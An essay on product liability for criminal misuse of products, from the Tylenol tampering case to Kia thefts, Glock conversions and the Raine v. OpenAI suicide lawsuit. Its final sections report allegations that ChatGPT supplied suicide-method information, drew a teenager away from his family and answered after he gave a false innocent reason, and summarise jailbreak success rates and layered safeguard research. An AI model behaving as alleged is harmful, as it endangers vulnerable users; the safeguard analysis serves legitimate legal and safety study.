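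Judge Bassler of the District of New Jersey dismissed *Port Authority of NY and NJ v. Arcadian Corp* in 1997. He cited *Elsroth* for the rule that under New York law a maker has no duty to prevent criminal tampering, even if it could easily have substituted a safer form of its product. He noted that the Port Authority had not specifically answered Goettel's analysis of the capsules. He also applied Goettel's reasoning on warnings, concluding that a notice to fertilizer dealers would probably not have stopped such determined people.

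Bassler gave *Robinson* more weight than Goettel had. He reasoned that if cutting a hole in a gate was a substantial alteration, turning fertilizer into a bomb certainly was. He did not consider Goettel's distinction between a product that someone strips of its protection and one that never had any. The Port Authority's complaint that the fertilizer lacked an additive was about the second kind of product.

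New Jersey law was less favourable to the makers. Bassler rejected their argument that criminal misuse always excuses a manufacturer, because under *Brown* and *Jurado* the test is whether a reasonable company could have expected the misuse. But he held that past explosions, including a 1970 bombing at the University of Wisconsin and attacks abroad, did not make this bombing more than a remote possibility. He added that imposing a duty would be unfair even if the attack had been foreseeable.

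The Tylenol case might have gone differently on foreseeability under that test. By 1986 a poisoner had already killed seven people by the same method, using the same brand and kind of capsule. That was far better warning than two explosions in the United States decades earlier. Elsroth would still have had to address Bassler's second point about fairness, and whether caplets would have stopped the killer.

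The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999). It cited *Elsroth* for the technical point that negligence and strict liability are in practice the same for design and warning claims in New York. The court's own rule was that makers need not prevent a criminal misuse "entirely foreign" to the product's purpose. That wording fits fertilizer used in a bomb better than it fits the poisoned Tylenol, because the poisoner relied on customers to use the capsules for their ordinary purpose.

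#### A bullet and a cockpit door

Other judges have reached the same result as Goettel without relying on his opinion. In December 1993, Colin Ferguson shot passengers on a Long Island commuter train with "Black Talon" bullets, which open into sharp points on impact, killing six people and wounding nineteen. In *McCarthy v. Sturm, Ruger and Co., Inc* (1996), Judge Baer of the Southern District of New York dismissed a suit against Olin, the bullets' manufacturer. He held that foreseeability cannot create a duty where none exists, and that Olin had no control over Ferguson. He did not mention *Elsroth*, although it came from the same court.

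Baer also refused to weigh the bullet's risks against its utility, because the risks came from its function and not from a defect. In a footnote he contrasted this with *Voss*, where the court applied the risk-utility test to a saw's guard. He thought that court would not have used the test to decide whether the blade was too sharp. The Second Circuit agreed with Baer in *McCarthy v. Olin Corporation* (1997), reasoning that there is no point in looking for a safer version of a product whose only use is to kill and maim. This distinction weakens the handgun analogy in *Elsroth*, because a tamper-resistant seal, or a solid caplet in place of a capsule, is more like the guard than the blade or the bullet.

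The clearest contrast with Goettel's no-duty ruling is *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), also from the Southern District of New York. Victims of two of the hijackings claimed that Boeing should have designed cockpit doors that kept intruders out. Boeing replied that it had no duty to stop terrorists from using an aircraft as a weapon. The judge, applying the laws of Virginia and Pennsylvania, let most of the claims proceed. He reasoned that hijackings were common enough to foresee, and that the danger of a plane crashing after somebody broke into the cockpit was "the very risk" that Boeing should have considered. He distinguished the fertilizer cases by reasoning that those makers could not have foreseen that terrorists would mix their product into a bomb.

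Boeing also pointed out that its doors met federal requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration later confirmed that the older doors existed mainly for privacy and that no rule had required them to withstand force. As in *Elsroth*, compliance could count as evidence but did not decide the case. The ruling is limited because it came before either side had gathered evidence and did not find that the doors were defective. But it shows that the general rule about other people's crimes has less force when a product is partly meant to keep criminals out, as the cockpit doors and the Tylenol seals were.

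#### Lawyers' advice

In *Keeping The Lid On Pandora's Box*, defence lawyers Woodbury, Gramling and Northrip (2011) quote the broadest part of *Elsroth*, the passage about cars, telephones and handguns, to argue that makers of lawful products should not be liable for crimes committed with them. They recommend arguing proximate cause first, and maintain that a criminal act will "almost always" break the chain of causation. One of their examples is a suit by Arkansas counties against the makers of cold medicine that criminals had turned into methamphetamine, which a federal appeals court rejected because it worried about a flood of similar claims against other industries.

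Courts do not always need such a broad rule. Law360's *A Criminal Act Severs The Chain Of Causation* (2012), also by a defence lawyer, describes a Texas case in which a bar customer hit a woman in the face with a long-necked beer bottle. She proposed stubby or plastic bottles as alternatives. Her design claim failed because she had not shown that these were economically feasible or how they would affect the bottle's usefulness. The court saw no need to decide whether the brewer owed a duty to design against assault. Elsroth's packaging claim failed in much the same way.

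Advice to engineers has been more cautious than the courtroom arguments. Design News' *Avoid liability for product tampering* (1998), a column by a lawyer who defended manufacturers, warns that people can get around most safeguards and that the legal test is whether the company's efforts were reasonable. It tells companies to check their files for earlier incidents and record the alternatives they considered. The lawyer had defended the maker of a carnival ride that the buyer altered to make it more thrilling. Excessive air pressure sent the ride out of control, killing one person and injuring 20. The maker contributed to a settlement, and the lawyer thought extra safeguards against over-pressurization might have reduced its legal risk.

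## Easily stolen Kias and easily converted Glocks

American teenagers began stealing Kias and Hyundais in large numbers in 2021, using methods shown in online videos. The thefts didn't require the unusual skill that Judge Goettel assumed was needed to get past the seals on a Tylenol package. Glock pistols raise a similar problem because a small illegal device can turn some models into machine guns. In both disputes, cities and states argue that the maker knew about a practical fix and left it out. The makers answer that they sold a lawful product and that a criminal did the harm.

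### Cars without an immobiliser

An immobiliser is an electronic device that stops an engine from starting without the correct key. In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), a case before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cities alleged that immobilisers had become standard across the industry by the 1990s. They said Hyundai and Kia fitted them to some of their more expensive cars but produced 25 models without an immobiliser or anything equivalent between 2011 and 2022. Minnesota's attorney general said the companies installed immobilisers on cars sold in Canada and Mexico, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025).

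In late 2020, a group of teenagers known as the "Kia Boyz" began posting videos showing how to steal these cars, often in under a minute. Dealership Guy (2025), a newsletter for car dealers, cites an insurance industry figure that thefts of the two brands rose 95 percent in the summer of 2022 compared with 2021. Minneapolis reported an 836 percent rise from 2021 to 2022. Car theft was also increasing overall, so the videos may not explain the whole rise, but the cities alleged that these models made up a disproportionate share of stolen cars. Thieves crashed them into bystanders and other vehicles, killing some people.

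The companies offered wheel locks and a software update, but the update could not be installed on some of the cars. At a news conference in December 2025, Minnesota officials introduced a man whose car had been stolen nine times, including seven times after the update.

The carmakers would have trouble relying on *Robinson*. Thieves did defeat the ignition lock, but the cities' complaint was about the immobilizer, the device that should have kept the engine from starting once the lock failed. The thieves did not remove it, because the cars were built without one.

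### Whether the makers owed the cities a duty

In December 2022, a judicial panel sent sixteen of the lawsuits to Judge James Selna in California as multidistrict litigation, a procedure that puts similar federal cases before one judge. Seventeen cities and towns in seven states then filed a joint complaint. They could not bring ordinary product liability claims because they were not the cars' users, so they sued mainly for negligence and public nuisance to recover what they had spent on the thefts, crashes and other crimes.

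The makers relied on the general rule that nobody has to control strangers to stop them from hurting others. Both sides agreed that no special relationship created an exception here. Hyundai argued that the cities wanted to impose "a duty to the world" (Eslinger, 2025, *'There Is No Duty To The World,' Hyundai Tells 9th Circ*). The cities replied that they wanted the makers to design cars with reasonable care before any thief was involved, not to control thieves.

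Selna sided with the cities in November 2023. He reasoned that a car maker that does less to prevent theft can foresee others having to spend more to deal with it. He called the burden of fitting reasonable anti-theft measures "relatively slight". He also dismissed the fear of unlimited liability, because the case concerned one decision by two companies.

That last answer needs some support, since Selna's point about foreseeability applies equally to bicycles, phones and front doors. Industry practice provides a limit, because a city would have a much weaker case against a company whose locks were as good as its competitors'.

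#### Wisconsin and Ohio

The Ninth Circuit upheld Selna's ruling under the laws of two states in June 2025. The majority in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025) explained that everyone in Wisconsin owes a duty of ordinary care "to the world at large" when harm is foreseeable. Hyundai had denied that almost exactly this duty existed. In Wisconsin, a special relationship matters only if the plaintiff claims the defendant owed more than ordinary care.

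On Ohio law, the judges followed a 2002 decision that let Cincinnati sue gun makers over how they designed and distributed their weapons. The judges reasoned that a duty to design a product carefully is different from a duty to protect people from criminals. Goettel had treated the two duties as much the same when he held that drug makers did not have to thwart tampering.

The full court declined to rehear the case, as Curley reported in *Hyundai, Kia Can't Get Rehearing On Cities' Car Theft MDL* (2025). The ruling is not binding precedent, and it decided only whether the cities had alleged enough to establish a duty. The judges had to assume the allegations were true, so they did not decide whether either company had been careless.

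#### New York's unanswered question

New York law was less clear, so the Ninth Circuit asked the state's highest court whether the carmakers owed its cities a duty of reasonable care. The closest precedent was *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which the same court held that gun makers owed the relatives of shooting victims no duty to market and distribute handguns carefully, because there were too many possible plaintiffs and the chain from manufacturer to shooter involved too many people.

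The Ninth Circuit saw important differences between the two cases. The guns in *Hamilton* had no defect, and the plaintiffs failed to show at trial that different marketing would have prevented their injuries. The cities said that the cars lacked a part that would have prevented or reduced the harm. Like a gun, though, a stolen car reaches its victim through several people's choices, and thousands of people and public bodies might have a claim.

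In September 2025, the New York Court of Appeals accepted the question in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025). Its answer would have shown whether Goettel had predicted New York law correctly in *Elsroth*, at least for crimes that a better design could have prevented. In February 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the court to reject any duty based solely on foreseeability. The U.S. Chamber (2026) lists the case as settled on April 3, with no decision before then.

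Other cities have settled too. Kansas City, Missouri, which sued in 2023, will put its share into a violence prevention fund (Brooks, 2026, *Kansas City, Missouri, to use Hyundai, Kia settlement proceeds for violence prevention*). A local news report quoted in *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026) describes the settlement as part of a nationwide agreement and adds that the city did not disclose the amount.

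#### The argument that the cars were lawful

The makers also argued that federal law overrode the cities' claims. Judge Bade, who dissented from both Ninth Circuit rulings, thought this argument should have ended the negligence claims. A federal safety standard sets minimum theft protection for cars, but regulators deliberately let manufacturers choose how to provide it. Under two Supreme Court decisions, state tort law cannot require a specific device if preserving that choice was a significant aim of the federal standard.

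The cities said they would have accepted an equivalent device. Bade was unconvinced, because their complaint mentioned "equivalent" technology only four times in 543 paragraphs. Selna had rejected the argument about federal law, and the Ninth Circuit's majority declined to consider it because the appeal was about duty.

This was probably the makers' best argument, because it would have defeated the claims however careless they had been. In *Elsroth*, by contrast, McNeil's compliance with the packaging rule was only evidence in its favour. But the makers' right to choose between methods would be a poor defence if their cars fell short of the federal minimum. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025), the states' settlement resolved allegations that the companies had violated federal vehicle safety law. Because of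 the settlement, no court ruled on those allegations in that case.

#### Causation

No court had to decide whether immobilisers would have prevented the cities' losses. The cities had better evidence available that immobilisers would have prevented thefts than Fred Brown had for his claim in New Jersey. Brown's expert could only guess whether an unusual screw thread would have stopped anyone from stripping a gas heater, but an expert on car theft could compare these models with versions of the same cars that had immobilisers.

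The rest of the causal chain was harder to prove. A thief who steals a car and then drives it into a crowd has made a second bad decision, and a city would have had to separate the cost of these crimes from its ordinary police budget. The carmakers demanded information from the cities, and Columbia Gorge News reports that a judge held five cities in contempt in 2025 for refusing to hand it over.

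### Insurers, owners and state governments

Insurers had a more direct claim, because an insurer that pays for a stolen car can generally take over the owner's right to sue whoever is responsible (called subrogation). In November 2023, Selna's court let several hundred insurers pursue claims for negligence, fraud, breach of warranty and violations of consumer protection law against the companies' American subsidiaries. The insurers sought more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Can’t Escape Insurers’ Claims Over Theft-Prone Cars* (2023).

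The insurers also sued the parent companies in South Korea, which argued that American courts had no power over them. On September 14, 2026, the Ninth Circuit revived those claims. Santiago reports in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (2026) that more than 70 percent of each company's shipments to the United States passed through California ports. The judges also noted that the parents sold cars without immobilisers in the United States while fitting them as standard to the same models in Canada. They treated both facts as showing that the companies had aimed their conduct at California. They did not decide whether the design was defective, and they sent one part of the jurisdiction test back to the lower court.

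The owners settled much earlier, in a 2023 deal that covered about nine million vehicles and included the software update, according to Urban Milwaukee's *$200 Million Kia-Hyundai Settlement Would Pay Vehicle Owners, City’s Lawsuit Ongoing*. Two people objected, arguing that the total was too low or that the deal shortchanged owners whose cars had not been stolen. The Ninth Circuit rejected their objections in January 2026, according to Clough's *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement* (2026), which values the settlement at $145 million. Courts review settlements for fairness, so the ruling did not decide whether the cars were defective.

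In December 2025, the companies settled with 36 attorneys general. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2025) lists the main terms:

- immobilisers on all future vehicles sold in the United States
- a free zinc-reinforced protector for the ignition lock on existing cars, including those that had previously qualified only for the software update
- up to $4.5 million for owners whose cars thieves damage
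- another $4.5 million for the states

Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Reach Settlement With State AGs Over Car Theft Wave* (2025) says the settlement's first term requires immobilisers "or equivalent technology". The makers therefore have some choice of method, as they do under the federal standard, but they must include the protection.

The repairs will cost far more than the payments. The companies estimated that they could cost more than $500 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). Owners have one year from receiving notice to get the protector fitted. Some will miss the deadline, and their cars will stay easy to steal. Any fix that depends on millions of people making an appointment has this disadvantage, which is a good reason to prefer a part that the factory installs.

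Most states settled by accepting a formal promise from the companies. Kelley Drye's *AGs Settle Two Car Manufacturer Multistates at the End of 2025* notes that California, Arizona and Washington instead obtained court judgments, as part of the settlement rather than after a trial.

### Glock pistols and the federal shield

The Ohio decision that helped the cities sue Hyundai and Kia was about guns, but a similar suit against a gun maker would now face a federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. The act bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over harm from the criminal misuse of a gun.

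A converted Glock pistol keeps firing while the trigger is held, instead of firing one shot per pull. Federal law treats the conversion device as a machine gun, and illegal possession can bring up to ten years in prison. Chicago sued Glock in March 2024, alleging that city police had recovered more than 1,100 converted Glocks in two years. Minnesota and New Jersey sued that December, and Maryland and Baltimore followed in February 2025. They allege that Glock has known about the problem for decades, that its pistols are unusually easy to convert, and that it could have changed the design.

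Glock's best argument is that it sells a legal pistol, that someone else makes the illegal device, and that installing the device is itself a serious crime. The converter also changes the product much more than a car thief changes a car. A New York court might well call this a substantial modification under *Robinson*. The governments reply, much like the argument in *Brown*, that a maker that can foresee a dangerous alteration should make it harder if it can do so at reasonable cost. Glock would have more trouble than the heater's maker claiming that it didn't know about the practice.

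#### How the statute changes the argument

The 2005 Act has an exception for design defects, but another clause removes most of it in cases like these. If a deliberate criminal act caused the gun to fire, the law treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the resulting injuries. A shooting victim who could show that Glock had ignored a simple fix might therefore still lose. The clause is nearly the opposite of section 449 of the Second Restatement, under which a crime does not excuse a company if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless.

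Governments have therefore turned to another exception, which covers a maker that knowingly violated a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that California's general laws on negligence and nuisance did not qualify, and it upheld the dismissal of claims against Glock by victims of a 1999 shooting. Several states, including New York, New Jersey and Illinois, have since passed laws aimed specifically at the gun industry. New Jersey's requires companies to have reasonable controls over how they make, sell and market guns.

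Two appellate decisions from 2025 bear on this strategy, though neither was about pistol conversion. The Second Circuit upheld New York's law against a general challenge by the industry but left open how the law would apply to a particular company. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Mexico had accused them of aiding illegal sales to traffickers, in part by not making serial numbers harder to remove. Justice Kagan wrote that federal law did not require this design change and that failing to make it did not make the companies accomplices.

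That answer helps Glock against any claim that it aided criminals. It helps less where a state law directly requires reasonable precautions, because the state does not then have to prove that Glock wanted anyone to commit a crime. The state must still show that Glock knowingly violated the law and that the law applies to the sale or marketing of guns. A claim based only on the design of Glock's trigger mechanism may not easily fit the words "sale or marketing."

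#### California's law and Glock's new models

California's Assembly Bill 1127, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, bars licensed dealers from selling pistols of a particular design that people can readily convert by hand or with common household tools. The ban takes effect on July 1, 2026, with exceptions such as sales to police. Like the FDA's approach to medicine seals, its standard is based on what a person with ordinary tools can do, and it does not require a pistol that nobody could ever convert. Gun-rights groups quickly challenged the law under the Second Amendment, an obstacle that rules on packaging and car locks do not face.

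The same month, Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its models and introduce a new "V" series. The company said this would simplify its range, but many commentators saw the redesign as an attempt to block existing conversion devices. Courts are reluctant to treat a later improvement as proof of a defect, but they can allow it as evidence that a different design was feasible if the maker disputes that. The new pistols could help the governments show that a safer design was feasible, a point on which John Elsroth's lawyer offered no evidence. The governments would first have to show that the new design is harder to convert. The change does not affect the millions of older pistols that people already own.

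## Raine v. OpenAI: the argument that a user got round the safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In November, OpenAI answered, among other things, that Adam had circumvented its safety features. This is the first prominent case in which an AI developer has pleaded that defence, and no court appears to have ruled on it as of early December 2026.

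### What the parents say was wrong with the design

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, alleges that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it about his distress. They say ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and never ended a conversation. They are suing in strict liability and negligence over the design and the lack of warnings. They argue that California law lets them use either the consumer test or the risk-utility test, and that GPT-4o, the model he used, fails both.

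Much of their case concerns OpenAI's guidelines for how ChatGPT should behave, which the company changed twice before he died.

| Date | What the guidelines told ChatGPT to do |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for self-harm content, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation" |
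| February 12, 2025 | Take "extra care" and not encourage or enable self-harm, a subject no longer on the list of disallowed content |

The parents read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they quote covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. OpenAI could therefore reply that it never told ChatGPT to turn away someone who described distress. The later guidelines still prohibited enabling self-harm. The parents' stronger point is that OpenAI told ChatGPT both to avoid enabling self-harm and to stay in the conversation whatever the user said, and that these instructions were hard to follow together.

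The parents also allege that OpenAI had a firmer safeguard and did not use it, since ChatGPT refused outright to provide the text of copyrighted books. Separate moderation software scored Adam's messages for risk and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 23 with more than 90 percent confidence, but nothing stopped the conversations. By the parents' figures, the software was no more than 50 percent confident about 196 of the flagged messages, so ending a conversation at every flag might have cut off many other users by mistake. A 90 percent threshold would still have stopped his conversations repeatedly. The software also underestimated risk, giving a score of zero to an alarming photograph he sent on the day he died.

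The third complaint is that the safeguards weaken in long conversations, which the parents say are the ordinary way to use ChatGPT. On the day the parents first sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The parents also cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions, in which it scored 100 percent on single messages and 73.5 percent in longer conversations. These test scores don't measure how often the safeguards fail in real conversations. But the lower score recalls the plastic shield in *Hoover*, which nobody had tested against repeated knocks.

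The Raines say that the explanation that the safeguards wore out in long conversations distracts from OpenAI's decision to remove the refusal rule, and that ChatGPT often gave their son no warning even at the start of a conversation. Both accounts weaken the circumvention defence. If OpenAI had removed the rule, he had less to circumvent, and if the rule was still there but failed in long conversations, the product itself failed.

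### The demand for refusals "that cannot be circumvented"

Besides damages, the parents want a court order that would require, among other things, age verification, automatic endings for conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits. The order would also require "hard-coded refusals for self-harm and suicide method inquiries that cannot be circumvented".

Courts and regulators do not require safeguards that nobody can get round. The FDA said in 1982 that tamper-proof packaging was not possible, and Judge Goettel rejected the packaging claim in *Elsroth* partly because he thought the plaintiff was demanding tamper-proof packaging. Taken literally, the Raines' demand has the same problem, because OpenAI would breach the order as soon as one user found a wording that got round the refusal. Hard-coding the refusal would not solve this, because software has to identify what a message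 is about before it can apply a fixed rule to it.

However, the demand is only one of the remedies the parents request under California's unfair competition law, and their design claims don't depend on it. Those claims require a safer, feasible design, and John Elsroth's packaging claim failed on that requirement. The Raines can point to a rule OpenAI used until 2024 and to refusals it was still using for copyrighted text. Their position is closer to Elsroth's on the caplets, which McNeil already sold. A court could also strike out the words "that cannot be circumvented" and still order a firmer refusal.

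OpenAI can reasonably respond to the comparison with copyright that a request for a named book is easier to recognise than what a distressed person means, and that a flat refusal may leave that person with nobody to talk to. But a refusal can also tell the person where to find help. The parents cite an open letter of September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. Under the risk-utility test, a jury would normally decide whether that would have been safer than continuing the conversation.

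### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. It argued that it should not be held responsible for the teenager's death, as Silberling (2025) reports in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. It blamed misuse, according to International Business Times UK's *Adam Raine*, and pointed out that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. It also relied on a limit on its liability, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025).

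OpenAI's other main argument was that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to the filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described significant risk factors going back several years before he used it. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said the original complaint had quoted selectively from chats that needed more context.

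The family's lawyer called OpenAI's response "disturbing". The parents had anticipated the misuse argument in their amended complaint, where they wrote that the death was the foreseeable outcome of OpenAI's decisions, not the result of "misuse or chance".

#### The terms of use

A usage policy works like the blender manual in *Davis*. OpenAI can fairly argue, as the Pennsylvania majority did, that forbidding a use does not prove the maker expected it. But a rule against using ChatGPT for suicide does little to protect a suicidal teenager, the person least likely to follow it, so it adds little to OpenAI's case that the design was safe.

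The limit on liability depends on an agreement between OpenAI and its user, but the parents are suing partly for their own loss. OpenAI would have to show why terms their son accepted should bind them.

#### The referrals to help

The more than 100 referrals over several months are substantial evidence in OpenAI's favour, because they suggest that one safeguard was working much of the time. But a referral is closer to a warning than to a guard, since it points the user to a safer course without blocking the dangerous one. According to the parents, ChatGPT would suggest getting help and then carry on with the subject. The referrals also suggest that the system had often detected the danger, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a false explanation had hidden it.

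The parents' own warning claim is partly about what OpenAI should have told families, so the referrals do not answer it either. The parents say the company should have disclosed that its safeguards weakened in long conversations and were easy to circumvent, and that this would have let them monitor or prevent their son's use. A similar claim succeeded in *Miller*, where a pizza-dough roller had an easily disabled safety switch.

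#### Causation

OpenAI is likely to rely heavily on evidence that Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts predated ChatGPT. His parents themselves quote a message in which he said the thoughts began when he was about 11. Earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim if ChatGPT's design was also a substantial factor in his death.

The Raines must still connect the defect to the death, which Fred Brown failed to do in his claim over the gas heater. Besides a missing obstacle, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and drew him away from people who might have helped. If so, ending the conversations would have removed an influence on him as well as a source of information. This gives them a better argument than Brown had, although nobody can be certain what a person in such distress would otherwise have done.

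### Did he alter anything?

Nobody suggests that Adam Raine changed the model. He typed messages and uploaded pictures. The model ran on OpenAI's computers, where only the company could change it or its instructions. His parents say it reached him "without any change in the condition" in which OpenAI had designed and distributed it. ChatGPT did store details about him and adapt its later replies to them, but OpenAI had switched that feature on by default.

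This is very different from cutting a hole in a safety gate. Even in New York, a court that read *Robinson* narrowly would treat his conduct as misuse and ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. California's consumer test, as the parents state it, also covers reasonably foreseeable uses.

One exchange described in the complaint fits the word "circumvented". ChatGPT at first resisted a question and offered crisis resources, then answered after Adam Raine gave an innocent reason for asking. But his parents allege that ChatGPT had just suggested a reason of that kind. They add that OpenAI, in its guidelines, instructed ChatGPT to assume good intentions and not to ask users for clarification. If the full transcripts support this, OpenAI will struggle to call the workaround unforeseeable, because its own product suggested it.

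OpenAI can reply that many people have legitimate reasons to ask about suicide, that it cannot check what they say, and that assuming they are all lying would make the product much less useful. This is a serious argument about the design, but it has limits. As with the forklift's removable guard in *Lopez*, a developer that makes an exception for legitimate purposes can predict that some people will use it for other purposes.

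The argument is also weaker for this user than for a stranger. By the time he gave the false reason, he had told ChatGPT a great deal about his state of mind, and its memory feature could carry information from one conversation to the next. In the last conversation, as the parents quote it, he gave no false reason. He said what he was planning, and ChatGPT replied that it understood and continued. As the complaint describes that exchange, the safeguard failed in ordinary conversation, without the user getting round it.

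A court may therefore have to examine the chats one exchange at a time. It will have better evidence than the judges had in most of the machine cases, because the record includes the messages. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, and it said in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The transcripts should show how many of the harmful replies followed a false explanation.

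### The cases in December 2026

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raines' lawsuit with eleven other suits against OpenAI and recommended that they be heard in San Francisco (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases, including any disputes over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a judge was assigned to the group. The combined proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

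*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on October 14, 2026, lawyers from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, filed four more suits that they expect to join the existing group of cases. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The misuse defence depends on what the chats contain, so a court is more likely to decide it at summary judgment or trial than from the complaints alone.

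Rulings in similar suits have dealt with other questions:

- In May 2025, a federal judge let a Florida mother sue Character.AI, another chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots, as reported in ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.
- K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law firm's review, describes a court that treated a mass-marketed chatbot app as a "product" at the pleading stage. That helps plaintiffs get as far as arguing about safeguards, but it does not settle what counts as misuse.
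- In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a federal suit over a murder-suicide. OpenAI had argued that the suit was too similar to one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

OpenAI has used a different defence in a case where a user hurt other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. This is closer to the drug company's argument in *Elsroth*, that it had no duty to stop a criminal, than to a claim that somebody defeated a safeguard.

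### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, relying on what the company had told the public about safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive and unfair trade practices and a public nuisance. It says that OpenAI assured parents the platform was safe for teenagers while exposing children to harm without parental oversight, and that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and helped mass shooters. The state estimates that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. It wants a court to stop the alleged practices and hold Altman personally liable.

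A deception claim depends on whether the safeguards matched what the company said about them. The words "SAFETY SEALED" on the Tylenol carton in *Elsroth* meant only that the bottle had a seal, and it did. An assurance that a chatbot is safe for teenagers is broader because it describes a result, not just a feature. OpenAI could have refusals, filters and parental controls and still have misled parents about how well they worked.

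Eight more states sued on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They too mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints call some of the guardrails easy to circumvent, and that similar claims are now before courts in nine states.

These suits make the circumvention defence riskier for OpenAI. In the Raine case in San Francisco, the company argues that getting round its safeguards was the user's own wrongdoing, but the states treat how easily users can do so as a reason to doubt what the company told parents. If OpenAI proves that a 16-year-old got past its safeguards by giving a false reason, the states can cite that as evidence that the safeguards were weak.

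## How hard AI refusals can be made to defeat, and at what cost

A plaintiff who claims an AI model was too easy to jailbreak will usually have to show that a safer design was feasible. John Elsroth's packaging claim failed partly because his lawyer had no evidence that any other package would have worked better. Plaintiffs suing over a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, could offer more evidence, because researchers have measured how long safeguards withstand expert attacks, how much computing power the safeguards use and how often they block ordinary requests. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has an interest in favorable results.

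### The layers around a hosted model

The innermost layer is the model's own training to refuse. Developers add classifiers around the model, which are the separate screening programs described earlier as filters. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one that checked what the user typed and another that checked the model's reply as it was generated. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited content, so it could update them by changing the list and generating new examples.

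Other safeguards apply to users rather than individual requests. Developers look for patterns of misuse after the fact, ban accounts, and restrict some capabilities to vetted customers. They also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks so they can fix the weaknesses before many people exploit them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this combination "defence-in-depth". It also reports that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of success would be about 7 percent. Closing the account after three attempts would then cut the attacker's overall chance from 50 percent to about 19 percent. The true benefit is probably smaller, because real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts.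 Even so, account monitoring can help without making the refusals themselves stronger.

Justice Zahra's argument for rewarding extra layers of protection in *Iliades* assumed that the layers would fail independently. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested something close to that assumption in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They built a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal signals while the model writes. Two ordinary classifiers tended to miss the same attacks, but the probe's mistakes overlapped less with theirs. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers did. This kind of evidence would help a developer defend its design more than a count of its layers would.

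### How long a breach takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests safeguards by trying to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts tried to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each system, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and more than seven hours and a new technique for the second.

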